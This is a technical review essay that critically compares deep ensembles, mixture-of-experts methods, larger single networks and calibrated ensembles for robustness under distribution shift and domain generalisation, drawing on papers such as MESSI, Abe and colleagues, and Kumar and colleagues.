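A mixture of experts looks like a weighted ensemble, but the experts share a backbone and train together. GMoE, an early example for domain generalisation, replaces parts of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches, with experts. OMoE forces the experts' outputs to be orthogonal so that they don't duplicate one another, and DynMoE adjusts the number of experts automatically. LFME uses several experts during training but keeps a single ResNet-50 for predictions.

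In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) introduce MESSI, which combines six experts with an invariance penalty. They argue that requiring invariance across all domains is too strict, since some useful features may be stable in only some of them. MESSI therefore aligns two domains only within an expert that handles the same class in both. Further loss terms make routing more decisive, spread the work across the experts and keep their outputs different.

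Nguyen and colleagues' theoretical example is less convincing than their experiments. The label is +1 or −1. In two domains it equals a feature $x_1$ while another feature $x_2$ is noise, and in two other domains the roles are reversed. They conclude that a representation invariant across all four domains must lose one of the useful features. But if the noise is also +1 or −1 with equal odds, the sum $x_1+x_2$ has the same distribution in all four domains for each label, so it is invariant. It also keeps all the information the two features carry about the label when the domain is unknown, as it is at test time.

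The experiments do support the milder claim that too much alignment does harm. On one PACS split, accuracy rose from 89.2% without a penalty to 91.7% at a penalty strength of 0.01, then fell to 84.1% at 1 and 16.1% at 10, which is close to chance for seven classes. In a test with rotated and coloured digits, Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of training domains to 17 while keeping the amount of data fixed. CORAL then scored 69.4% with its weakest penalty and 59.8% with its strongest.

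MESSI averaged 66.2% on four DomainBed datasets (VLCS is missing) with DeiT-S/16, a small transformer. The standard model with the same backbone averaged 61.9%, DynMoE 62.3%, OMoE 63.1% and GMoE 64.2%. The ResNet-50 results in the same comparison understate the older invariance methods' accuracy. IRM averages 52.2% and CORAL 58.1%, but in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results they average 58.7% and 60.7% on the same four datasets.

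### Controls with the same architecture

MESSI has about 28.8 million trainable parameters, apart from the final classifier, and GMoE has about 33.8 million, so a larger parameter count can't explain MESSI's lead over GMoE. It could help explain MESSI's lead over the standard model, because the experts and router add about 7.1 million parameters to a backbone of 21.7 million. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing parameter counts alone does not isolate the effect of the training mechanism, and they trained the same architecture with different losses on PACS.

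| System | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Standard DeiT-S/16, no experts | 86.2 |
| Experts, classification loss only | 89.1 |
| Experts, all domains aligned | 87.1 |
| Experts, random pairs aligned | 87.0 |
| Experts, MESSI's alignment without the terms for decisive and balanced routing | 89.0 |
| Experts, all of MESSI's terms except alignment | 86.9 |
| Full MESSI | 90.9 |

MESSI's total gain over the standard model is 4.7 points, of which 2.9 come from adding the experts and 1.8 from the special training. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise the drop of 4.0 points when they remove alignment from the full method, but the resulting network performs worse than one trained with the classification loss alone. The routing terms therefore appear to hurt performance when used without alignment. Alignment has no effect on its own, so only the combination helps. The fairest estimate of its benefit is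 1.8 points, based on three seeds on one dataset.

Aligning random pairs adds little as an independent check because the random selection overlapped almost completely with the alignment of all domains. The overlap fits the two controls' nearly identical scores.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test an ensemble of standard backbones, but the results of Arpit and colleagues allow a rough guess at how one would perform. On the four datasets that both used, an ensemble of six models scored higher than a single model by 3.1 points with ResNet-50, 4.0 with ResNeXt-50 and 4.6 with RegNetY-16GF. Similar gains would put an ensemble of six DeiT-S/16 networks between 65.0% and 66.5%, about level with MESSI's 66.2%. On PACS alone, the same reasoning gives about 89%, below MESSI and close to the experts trained with the classification loss.

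The ensemble would need far more parameters, about 130 million, and six passes per image, but its training might take no longer. A thousand training steps took 1,286 seconds for MESSI and 210 for GMoE, which uses the same backbone. If a standard DeiT-S/16 trains at least as fast as GMoE, training six of them for a thousand steps each would take at most 1,260 seconds. A weight-averaged DeiT-S/16 would need even less compute. Nguyen and colleagues tested neither baseline.

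Another way to hold capacity fixed is to freeze the backbone and train only what comes after it. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) does this, and its method beat recent alternatives by about two to four points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. With the whole ResNet-18 fine-tuned and PACS photos held out, the method scored 95.0%, the standard model 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photos are the easiest domain for a network pretrained on photographs, so this test can't show whether the advantage would also vanish on sketches. But an advantage measured with a frozen backbone may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

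Controls with the same architecture can show which part of the loss produces a gain, which an ensemble of standard models can't do. But they don't show whether plain averaging would have gained as much, or whether the special training would still help an ensemble. An ensemble of standard backbones would test the first. Testing the second requires two more ensembles, one of full MESSI networks and one of the same networks trained with the classification loss alone.

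## An ensemble against one larger network

In the earlier cases, ensembles of standard models gained up to several points on shifted data, although they are not designed to handle fog, sketches or unfamiliar backgrounds. If averaging only makes a model better at its task, a good enough single network should show the same gain. But if disagreement between members helps specifically when the data change, an ensemble is itself a robustness method, and a layer that performs equally well has matched more than a control for size and averaging.

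Abe and colleagues looked for a special benefit from disagreement among ensemble members and found almost no sign of one. They mainly tested for effective robustness, the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy doesn't predict.

### Where ensembles fall on the line

They needed many single networks to establish the trend. For CIFAR-10, they reused 137 networks that Miller and colleagues trained for a 2021 study, covering 32 architectures with two to five seeds each. For ImageNet, they reused the 78 standard networks from Taori and colleagues. They also obtained five seeds each of ten more CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), and built each ensemble from four of the five seeds.

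The test sets cover natural and synthetic shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets that follow the original collection procedures. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but its images are shrunken ImageNet photographs. The synthetic shifts are the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

Abe and colleagues plotted each model's OOD error against its ID error. The ensembles lay among the single networks, usually closer to the low-error end than their own members. Effectively robust ensembles would have lain below the line that the single networks form. Abe and colleagues then fitted separate lines to the single networks and the ensembles.

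| | CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, single networks | 0.029 ± 0.006 | 0.105 ± 0.002 |
| Coefficient, ensembles | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 0.101 ± 0.001 |
| $R^2$, single networks | 0.883 | 0.994 |
| $R^2$, ensembles | 0.848 | 0.995 |
| $R^2$, one line for both | 0.853 | 0.995 |

The ± figures are standard errors. The coefficients are far below 1, probably because Abe and colleagues rescaled the ID errors before fitting. They write that the coefficients differ by at most 1%, but this is true only of the absolute difference, 0.01. In relative terms, the ensembles' coefficient on CIFAR-10 is about a third larger. That gap is 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

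Two parallel lines, one above the other, could also have similar coefficients. The last row of the table is better evidence of whether there is one line or two. On ImageNet, a single line through all 367 models explains 99.5% of the variance in OOD error, as much as the separate lines do, so ensembles are unlikely to lie consistently below single networks. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker. The figures printed for CIFAR-10.1 are also all identical to those for CINIC-10, presumably by mistake, so only the plot supports the conclusion for that shift.

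Ensembles also followed the single-network trend on log-likelihood and the Brier score. The calibration results are less clear. A network's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary images is a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones, so there is no trend to compare ensembles with, and on CIFAR-10.1 the ensembles did somewhat better than single networks with the same in-distribution ECE. Abe and colleagues therefore preferred a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. It gave a usable linear trend on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the networks split into two groups and one line explained only 11% of the variance. This uncertainty matters because the ensemble's clearest advantage in the 2019 benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues was in calibration on strongly corrupted images.

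Under strong corruption, even the accuracies of single networks did not fall close to a line. Those of the ensembles were scattered over the same region, so ensembles showed no advantage there either.

Ensembles of mixed architectures also fell on the line. Abe and colleagues built them by sorting their networks by ID accuracy and averaging four drawn at random from the same accuracy range. They also tested 18 single networks that imitate ensembles, and these fell on the line too. Five used Monte Carlo dropout and 13 used MIMO, which trains one network to classify several images at once, then gives it several copies of the same image at test time. Their main text also lists BatchEnsemble, but the detailed count does not include it. BatchEnsemble would probably fall on the line as well, since Zamyatin and colleagues found that it behaves much like a single model.

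### Gains on the same images

An ensemble and a larger network could have the same average score while improving on different images. To check, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a network of the same depth with wider layers. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, and their accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 were 86.1% and 86.3%, respectively. For every image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

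These correlations are inflated because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18. If that network happens to do badly on an image, almost any replacement will improve on it. Even if the scores of three models varied independently from image to image, with equal variance, the improvements of two of them over the third would have a correlation of 0.5.

To address this, Abe and colleagues added controls in which they replaced the ensemble with a second large network, or the large network with a second ensemble. They then used a statistical test to compare the resulting patterns of improvement. None of the differences was significant, and all the test statistics were well below their thresholds. The same was true with four VGG-11s in place of the ResNet-18s and CINIC-10 as the shifted test set. As far as these tests could detect, an ensemble resembles a larger network about as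 much as two larger networks resemble each other, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none.

Abe and colleagues matched the models in this comparison by performance and did not equalise parameters or compute, so a practitioner can't tell from it which uses fewer resources. They still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

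### Disagreement does not detect a shift

Members disagree more on shifted images, which is the usual explanation for an ensemble's caution about them. Abe and colleagues examined this with a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class:

$$U(f)=1-\sum_{c}p_c^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. By the same algebra as the Brier identity, the ensemble's uncertainty is the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions. In a two-class problem, three members that assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to one class have uncertainties of 0.18, 0.48 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.36. Their average prediction, 0.6, has an uncertainty of 0.48, which exceeds that mean by the variance, 0.12.

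As expected, the variance was higher on the shifted test sets, but the individual members were also less certain there. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same, differing by about 1% in their main examples. The result held for most combinations of network and natural shift. A few synthetic corruptions were exceptions, such as the strongest Gaussian noise for one DenseNet, but they followed no consistent pattern.

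They contrast this with a Gaussian process, a model simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation. The model's equivalent of ensemble disagreement rises far from its training data, even when the estimated noise in the data stays the same. Disagreement in a deep ensemble seems instead to reflect how difficult an image is for the individual networks, whatever makes it difficult.

### Why ID accuracy belongs in the comparison

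If ensembles lie on the line, a method can tie with one on shifted data and still lie above it. In the VOneBlock results of Baidya and colleagues, for example, an ensemble of eight ResNet18s and a single VOneResNet18 nearly tied on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, at 25.3% and 24.5%, but their accuracies on clean images were 62.9% and 52.3%.

The ensemble can help estimate the line when nobody has tested a large collection of networks. Going from one ResNet18 to eight raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points and corrupted accuracy by 2.2, or about 0.55 points per point of clean accuracy. Extending that trend down to 52.3% clean accuracy predicts a corrupted accuracy of just under 20%. The VOneResNet18 is almost five points above this. A line through two points is a crude estimate, especially beyond the range of the data and for synthetic corruptions, but it shows how much information is lost when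 a study reports only corrupted scores.

The ensemble is still more accurate on both kinds of image. The VOneResNet18's position above the line only makes it more likely that the front-end has a specific effect on corrupted images, which is the question in a study of invariance. A tie at equal ID accuracy would instead suggest that the layer and the ensemble had both just improved the model in general.

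### Larger and more similar members

The $F+V/M$ rule suggests making members disagree more, since averaging removes variance. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles with four training methods that encourage or discourage disagreement. One of them minimises

$$\ell(\bar f,y)+(\gamma+1)\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(f_i,y)-\ell(\bar f,y)\right]$$

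where $\ell$ is the loss, $y$ the true label and $\bar f$ the ensemble's prediction. The term in square brackets measures disagreement, because it is zero when all members predict the same thing. At $\gamma=0$ the objective reduces to the members' average loss, as in ordinary training. Negative values of $\gamma$ encourage disagreement and positive ones penalise it.

Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, such as ResNet-8. It worsened 61% of the ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on another 29%. Three ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet reached 71.5% with ordinary training, 71.1% at $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.2% at $\gamma=-0.9$. Penalising disagreement did not harm most large-network ensembles and sometimes helped. The results on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern.

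This happens because large networks are already right and confident about most images. If four members all give the true class a probability of 0.98, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less confident. If one falls to 0.58, the average drops to 0.88 with no benefit. A method could avoid this by encouraging disagreement only on images the ensemble would get wrong, but those images would have to be identified in advance. In the experiments, an ordinary ensemble would have been correct on many of the predictions where disagreement rose most.

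In another comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, the best ones consisted of the strongest individual networks, even though those networks disagreed least. This was also true on CINIC-10 and on ImageNet images with added noise. When Abe and colleagues made ResNets wider or deeper, disagreement first grew and then shrank. Beyond a certain size, all of the ensemble's improvement came from better members.

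If large networks disagree less, averaging them should gain less, and an ensemble of them should be an easier baseline to beat than an ensemble of small networks. On DomainBed, however, Arpit and colleagues gained 2.8 points by averaging six ResNet-50 models and 4.1 points by averaging six of the much larger RegNetY-16GF models. The two networks also differed in their pretraining data, and the gains were in accuracy on unseen domains, so this result may not conflict with the finding that large networks disagree less.

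Making the members larger can even make an ensemble worse. Kobayashi, von Oswald and Grewe's workshop paper *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles* (2021) studied networks already much larger than they needed to be to fit their training data. Enlarging them further raised the ensemble's test loss and worsened its calibration and detection of OOD inputs. Longer training had a similar effect, so stopping early might help. In contrast, the ResNet ensembles in the 2023 study kept improving with width and depth. Regularisation could explain the difference, but neither study establishes whether it does.

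### Two ways to lower the same loss

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, dispute the idea that an ensemble and a larger network improve in the same way. They trained 100 seeds of each of ten networks on each of three image datasets, 3,000 training runs in total. Two seeds of the same network gave different probabilities for individual images, but over a test set the probabilities they assigned to the true classes had almost the same distribution. They call this *distributional equivalence*.

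They use it to explain why an ensemble beats its best member. The usual argument, from Jensen's inequality (the general form of the Brier identity), guarantees only that the ensemble beats the average member. Their proof is for an infinite ensemble of networks that give every class a probability of 0 or 1. The result seems to supplement Jensen's inequality, although they present it as a replacement. If all members have the same distribution of predictions, they also have the same average loss, so the best member is no better than the average one. An ensemble that beats the average member, as Jensen's inequality guarantees, therefore also beats the best one.

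A more useful result is that two networks are enough to estimate the score of an infinite ensemble. Wang and Wang count only the true class in the Brier score. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that two seeds give to the true class and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test images, the infinite ensemble's score is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1f_2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[f_1]+1$$

This follows from expanding $(1-\bar f)^2$, because the average of $\bar f^2$ equals the average product of two independent members. Suppose the true class gets an average probability of 0.85, the mean squared probability is 0.80, and the mean product of the two seeds' probabilities is 0.76. A single network scores 0.80 − 1.70 + 1 = 0.10 and an infinite ensemble 0.76 − 1.70 + 1 = 0.06. By the $F+V/M$ rule, four members would score 0.07. A study that has enough compute for only two seeds of its standard model could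 therefore still estimate how a larger ensemble would do. Wang and Wang checked the estimate on ordinary test sets, and it might be less precise on shifted data if seeds vary more there.

The calculation also shows that averaging predictions leaves the mean probability of the true class unchanged, at 0.85 in the example, and lowers the loss by evening out the differences between seeds. A larger network lowers the loss by raising that mean. Wang and Wang conclude that the two methods work in completely distinct ways.

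This is compatible with the image-by-image correlations. Suppose half the seeds give an image's true class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Their scores average 0.41, while the ensemble predicts 0.5 and scores 0.25. A larger network might predict 0.8 and score 0.04. Both improve on this image, and neither can improve much on an image where every seed already gives the true class 0.99. The gains can therefore fall on the same images even though the ensemble and the larger network change the predictions differently. Since Wang and Wang did not test shifted data, their result doesn't contradict the finding that ensembles lack effective robustness.

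### Language models with limited data

Abe and colleagues found that a larger single network could match the ensembles they tested in image classification. Dern and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for very large random-feature models. The strongest evidence against a general equivalence comes from language models, where Kim and colleagues estimated that no single network trained on their 200 million tokens, however large, could get below a loss of 3.43, but that ensembles could.

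Ensembles also outperform single models at equal parameter counts. The curve fitted to single models predicts a loss of $3.43+0.05/N^{1.02}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.2 billion parameters, this is about 3.47, while an ensemble with the same total reached 3.37. At 2.4 billion, the predicted loss is about 3.45, while an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each reached 3.32.

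But the members must be large enough. Even an infinite ensemble of 150-million-parameter members would do worse than the limit for single models. Increasing both the number and the size of the members worked best, and Kim and colleagues estimate a limit of 3.17 for this approach.

A single small network can represent most of what the ensemble learned, as Kim and colleagues showed in a distillation experiment. They generated text with the ensemble of eight and trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. A single network doesn't find this solution when trained in the usual way on the original text alone, but the main obstacle is not its capacity, in the sense of what it can represent.

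All these losses were measured on held-out text from the same source as the training data, so they are ID results. Kim and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, where models with a lower loss made fewer errors. Ensembles broadly followed the same pattern as single models. Nobody fitted separate lines for the two, as Abe and colleagues did for images, but nothing suggests that the ensembles did better on the questions than their loss would predict.

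In another experiment, they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. One model trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks. An ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%, more than the 39.2% of a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. The ensemble made up for a shortage of data, and the experiment did not include a larger single model.

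### A control with little extra compute

Even the smallest ensemble of identical networks doubles the compute, while a robustness layer may add only a tenth. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, developed a cheaper kind of ensemble that could make the comparison fairer. They pair a large network with a much smaller one, the "sidekick", and add up their raw class scores with different weights:

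$$f_{\text{duo}}(x)=T_{\text{large}}\,f_{\text{large}}(x)+T_{\text{small}}\,f_{\text{small}}(x)$$

They choose the two weights to maximise the likelihood of held-out in-distribution data. If the small network doesn't improve this likelihood, its weight can fall to zero, which leaves the large network's prediction unchanged.

In one possible pair, the large network has 89 million parameters and an ImageNet accuracy of 84.1%, and the small one has 9 million parameters and an accuracy of 79.7%. The large network needs 15 billion operations per image and the small one needs 1.6 billion, so running both takes about 11% more computation than running the large network alone.

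Zhou and colleagues paired four large networks with many small ones and evaluated the pairs on five test sets. Two of these, ImageNetV2 and a set of wildlife photographs from camera locations absent from training, involve natural shifts. Accuracy (or F1 for the wildlife data, because it better suits unequal class sizes) improved consistently when the small network added at least 10% to the compute. When it added less, performance did not improve and occasionally fell slightly. Weighting both networks equally made very uneven pairs significantly worse than the large network alone.

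Pairing also made correct and incorrect answers easier to separate by confidence in almost every case, even when the small network was tiny. Better accuracy does not fully explain this, because it still happened when Zhou and colleagues kept the large network's answers and took only the confidence from the pair.

They propose the method for practical use and do not discuss it as an experimental control. A researcher whose layer adds 15% to the compute could use it as one by ensembling the standard model with a small network that uses the same amount of extra compute. Ensembling the layered network with the same small network would then show whether the layer still adds anything. For methods like MESSI, whose experts and router add about a third to the parameters of its backbone, this control could be more informative than an ensemble of six.

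Such a pair is not necessarily a clean control, because the two networks usually differ in architecture and sometimes in pretraining. The small network should use the same data and training recipe as the standard model, since training on noisy or blurred images would add a separate source of robustness. For a layer that adds only 1% or 2% to the compute, a second network of matching size would be too small to raise accuracy, so the pair would be no harder to beat than the standard model. Zhou and colleagues report performance on shifted data but do not measure effective robustness, so it is unknown whether the pairs lie on the line as ordinary ensembles do.

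### A shortcut in the background

Abe and colleagues studied shifts that make images harder to recognise or change how people collected them. Another kind of shift breaks a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not afterwards. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested ensembles on an artificial shortcut.

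The images show a black digit in front of a small photograph. Each of the ten digits has its own set of $N$ photographs, which never appear behind another digit in training. A network can therefore learn to recognise the digits, or it can memorise which photographs go with which label, though memorising gets harder as $N$ grows.

Hidayat used two kinds of shifted test. In the *seen-shuffle* test, the photographs are the same as in training, but a permutation reassigns the sets to different digits, so the background becomes misleading. In the other test, the photographs are new, which removes the shortcut but also makes the backgrounds unfamiliar. The main network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters. Hidayat trained it for 30 epochs with squared error as the loss. The LeNet results are averages over five versions of the dataset, with four training runs on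 each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Training loss | Photographs per digit | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen-shuffle | Squared error | 4 | 37.5 | 42.1 |
| Seen-shuffle | Squared error | 8 | 71.3 | 88.4 |
| New photographs | Squared error | 4 | 45.7 | 67.6 |
| Seen-shuffle | Cross-entropy | 8 | 38.2 | 37.3 |

The largest gain in the seen-shuffle test is 17.1 points, with eight photographs per digit (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). With very few photographs, every seed relies on the background, so averaging cannot correct their shared error. With 32 or more, a single network already gets over 91%. In between, some seeds rely on the background more than others, so averaging helps.

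Hidayat also measured how often the predicted digit was the one whose set the background came from. This rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for eight. The second figure can exceed the ensemble's 11.6% error rate only if some images kept a background from their own digit's set. If the ten sets were permuted at random, one would stay in place on average, and even a perfect digit recogniser would have a rate of about 10%. Harmful background-following would then have fallen from roughly 17% of images to 6%, a larger relative drop than in the published figures. The measure applies to the averaged prediction, so it doesn't show that any individual member relied less on the background.

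These ensembles look more robust than the ones that Abe and colleagues studied. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was high throughout, so improvement on that set could hardly explain a 17-point gain on the shuffled set. However, Hidayat did not fit a line to single networks, and when ID accuracy is close to 100%, a small change in it may accompany a large change in accuracy on other test sets. The finding that ensembles lack effective robustness may not extend to shortcuts that some seeds learn and others don't.

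The benefit also depended heavily on the training loss. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, eight networks did no better than one when there were eight photographs per digit. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at 16 photographs per digit. Hidayat trained with a constant learning rate of 1.0 and no weight decay, and did not test whether other settings would change this.

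Hidayat compared an ensemble of two 16-layer WideResNets, with 349,000 parameters in total, with one 28-layer WideResNet, with 369,000. With 16 photographs per digit, the larger network was 25.4 points more accurate on the shuffled test (confidence interval 7.4 to 42.5 points). The comparison excludes runs that scored below 90% on ordinary test images, which removed 6 of 20 results for the smaller network and 1 of 10 for the larger. The ensemble is also a weak baseline because it has only two members.

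More parameters did not generally protect against the shortcut. LeNet is by far the smallest of the three networks, yet with eight photographs per digit, one LeNet scored 71.3%, the 16-layer WideResNet 13.0% and the 28-layer WideResNet 26.6%. Eight LeNets, which together have about 496,000 parameters, somewhat more than the 28-layer network, scored 88.4%. At a similar parameter count, the architecture of the ensemble's members therefore affects whether the ensemble or the single larger network scores higher.

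## Ensembles that mix different kinds of model

Most of the ensembles discussed so far average networks of one kind. Abe and colleagues also mixed architectures, and those ensembles stayed on the trend for single networks. Baidya and colleagues mixed versions of one front-end. Another option is to average a standard model with one trained for robustness. The two may complement each other, because robustness training often raises accuracy on shifted data but lowers it on ordinary data.

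The trade-off can be large. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, can classify ImageNet photographs without further training by finding the label that best fits each image. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP used this way scored 68.4% on ImageNet, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects, CLIP scored 77.5% without fine-tuning and 52.4% with it. Choosing the more robust version would therefore lose about 13 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

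### Calibrated ensembles

Kumar and colleagues apply temperature scaling to each model separately and then average the two sets of probabilities. They choose each temperature to make the model's mean confidence on held-out ID data equal its accuracy on that data, so the procedure needs no OOD data.

Without calibration, an overconfident model would have too much influence. In an invented example with two classes, the standard model needs a temperature of 3 and the robust model needs no correction. The standard model's raw score for the true class is 6 higher than for the wrong class on an ordinary photograph and 3 lower on a shifted one. Calibration reduces these margins to 2 and 1. The table gives the probability of the true class.

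| | Ordinary photograph | Shifted photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, uncalibrated | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| Standard model, calibrated | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Robust model | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Average without calibration | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Average with calibration | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Without calibration, the standard model determines the ensemble's answer for both photographs, and the ensemble gets the shifted one wrong. With calibration, the standard model still determines the answer for the ordinary photograph, but the robust model determines it for the shifted one. The ensemble then gets both right, although each model alone gets one wrong.

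Calibration on ID data does not guarantee this result, because confidence can still be misleading on shifted data. On satellite data from Africa, the calibrated robust model was about five points more accurate than the standard model but had a lower mean confidence, 66% against 72%. The ensemble still did slightly better than the robust model. Its answers depend on the two models' confidence on each input, so it can do well even when their average confidence does not reflect their relative accuracy.

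### Results on eleven natural shifts

Kumar and colleagues mostly reused models from earlier studies, which covered several ways to make a model robust. The nine in-distribution (ID) datasets have eleven shifted test sets between them, three for ImageNet and one for each of the others.

| ID data | OOD data | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Landcover: satellite measurements outside Africa | Africa | Extra pretraining, no climate data as input |
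| Cropland: satellite images of three US states | Two other states | Extra pretraining, no location or vegetation data as input |
| CelebA: faces without hats | Faces with hats | Extra pretraining, no attribute tags as input |
| Living-17: some species of each animal | Other species | Pretrained network with only the last layer trained |
| Entity-30: some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes | Same |
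| DomainNet: sketches | Photographs | Same |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another collection of similar classes | Same |
| iWildCam: wildlife photographs | New camera locations | CORAL |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP without fine-tuning |

The ensemble had the best average accuracy on both kinds of data.

| Average accuracy | Standard model | Robust model | Calibrated ensemble |
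|---|---|---|---|
| ID data | 88.7 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| OOD data | 65.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |

The ensemble matched or beat the better of its two members on eight of the nine in-distribution test sets and ten of the eleven out-of-distribution ones.

Calibration accounts for only part of the improvement. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrated Ensembles*, an earlier workshop version, that a plain average already matched the standard model's ID accuracy and lost only a little OOD accuracy relative to the robust model. In the 2022 results, calibration added about one point of OOD accuracy on average over the eleven shifts. More than half of that gain came from DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.1%.

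Tuning the weights of the models for the best accuracy on held-out ID data did worse on shifted data than a plain average. Over the eleven natural shifts and three artificial ones, the tuned ensemble scored 72.1%, the plain average 73.1% and the calibrated ensemble 74.7%. Tuning on ID data tends to put more weight on the standard model, because that model is usually more accurate on that data.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the ensemble with *self-training*, which uses a model's predictions as labels for additional unlabelled data. They made this comparison on the three datasets for which an earlier study had trained self-trained models.

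| | Cropland: ID | OOD | Landcover: ID | OOD | CelebA: ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 95.3 | 90.6 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 93.1 | 78.7 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 95.6 | 91.3 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 94.5 | 77.6 |

The ensemble is more accurate than self-training on ID data. The abstract also reports higher OOD accuracy for the ensemble, but a tie is a fairer description, because self-training is slightly ahead on two of the three shifted test sets and averages 76.8% OOD against the ensemble's 76.6%. The ensemble needs no unlabelled data, but it takes twice as much computation per prediction as self-training, which produces a single model.

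### When the standard model is misleading

Kumar and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model in which the two members make independent errors. Let $r$ and $s$ be the outputs of the robust and standard models. If these are independent once the true class $y$ is known, and all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y\mid r,s)\propto P(y\mid r)\,P(y\mid s)$$

The best possible way to combine the models is then to multiply their calibrated probabilities and rescale the products to sum to 1. In a two-class problem, if one model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.7, the combined probability is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 0.90. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues average the probabilities instead, because averaging was a little more reliable on shifted data.

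The standard model may rely on a feature that disappears under the shift, such as the shaggy mane of one species of bear. In the simplified analysis, the standard model then gives every class the same probability, so the robust model alone determines the ensemble's prediction. Real networks fit this analysis less well. After calibration on ID data, the standard models still had an average calibration error of 11.3% on shifted data, compared with 6.8% for the robust models. Two networks that learned from the same images are also unlikely to make fully independent errors.

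The argument fails when a feature starts to indicate the wrong class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water. The test measures accuracy on the group of images that a model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. The background makes the standard model confidently wrong on these images, and averaging carries its error into the ensemble. Across this dataset and two text datasets with similar shortcuts, worst-group accuracy averaged 60.9% for the standard models, 83.2% for the robust models and about 75% for the calibrated ensembles. The robust model alone is therefore a better choice for someone who expects such a shift.

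### Pairs of the same kind

The main comparison is between two models and one, so part of the gain may come from having a second model. A fair test also needs a pair of standard models and a pair of robust models. In the four-cell design, these pairs are cells B and D with two members each, and the mixed pair is a fifth system.

Kumar and colleagues tested these pairs on six of the datasets and calibrated every member. On three datasets (Entity-30, CIFAR-10 and Landcover), the robust model was clearly less accurate than the standard model on ID data. On the other three, it was at least as accurate, so there was no trade-off to remove. The last two columns show averages over only the three datasets with a trade-off.

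| Pair | ID, six datasets | OOD, six datasets | ID, with trade-off | OOD, with trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7 | 68.8 | 89.9 | 67.6 |
| Two robust models | 89.7 | 76.2 | 85.4 | 69.8 |
| One of each | 91.8 | 76.5 | 89.4 | 70.9 |

Over all six datasets, the mixed pair is only 0.3 points better than two robust models on shifted data, though it does better on ID data. The case for mixing is clearest on the datasets with a trade-off, where the mixed pair comes within half a point of two standard models on ID data and is 1.1 points better than two robust models on shifted data.

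Comparison with the same-type pairs also qualifies the claim that the ensemble beats both of its members. On the datasets with a trade-off, a single standard model averages 89.3% on ID data. The mixed pair keeps that accuracy, at 89.4%, but a pair of standard models reaches 89.9%.

The advantage on shifted data is less certain, because two robust models can be a weak control. Most of the 1.1 points come from CIFAR-10, where the mixed pair scored 87.3% on the shifted images and the robust pair 85.1%. The robust models for this dataset are made by training only the last layer of a pretrained network. Two such models can be almost identical, and adding the second changed neither the ID accuracy (92.0%) nor the OOD accuracy (85.1%). Two robust models built on different pretrained networks would probably disagree more and make a stronger control.

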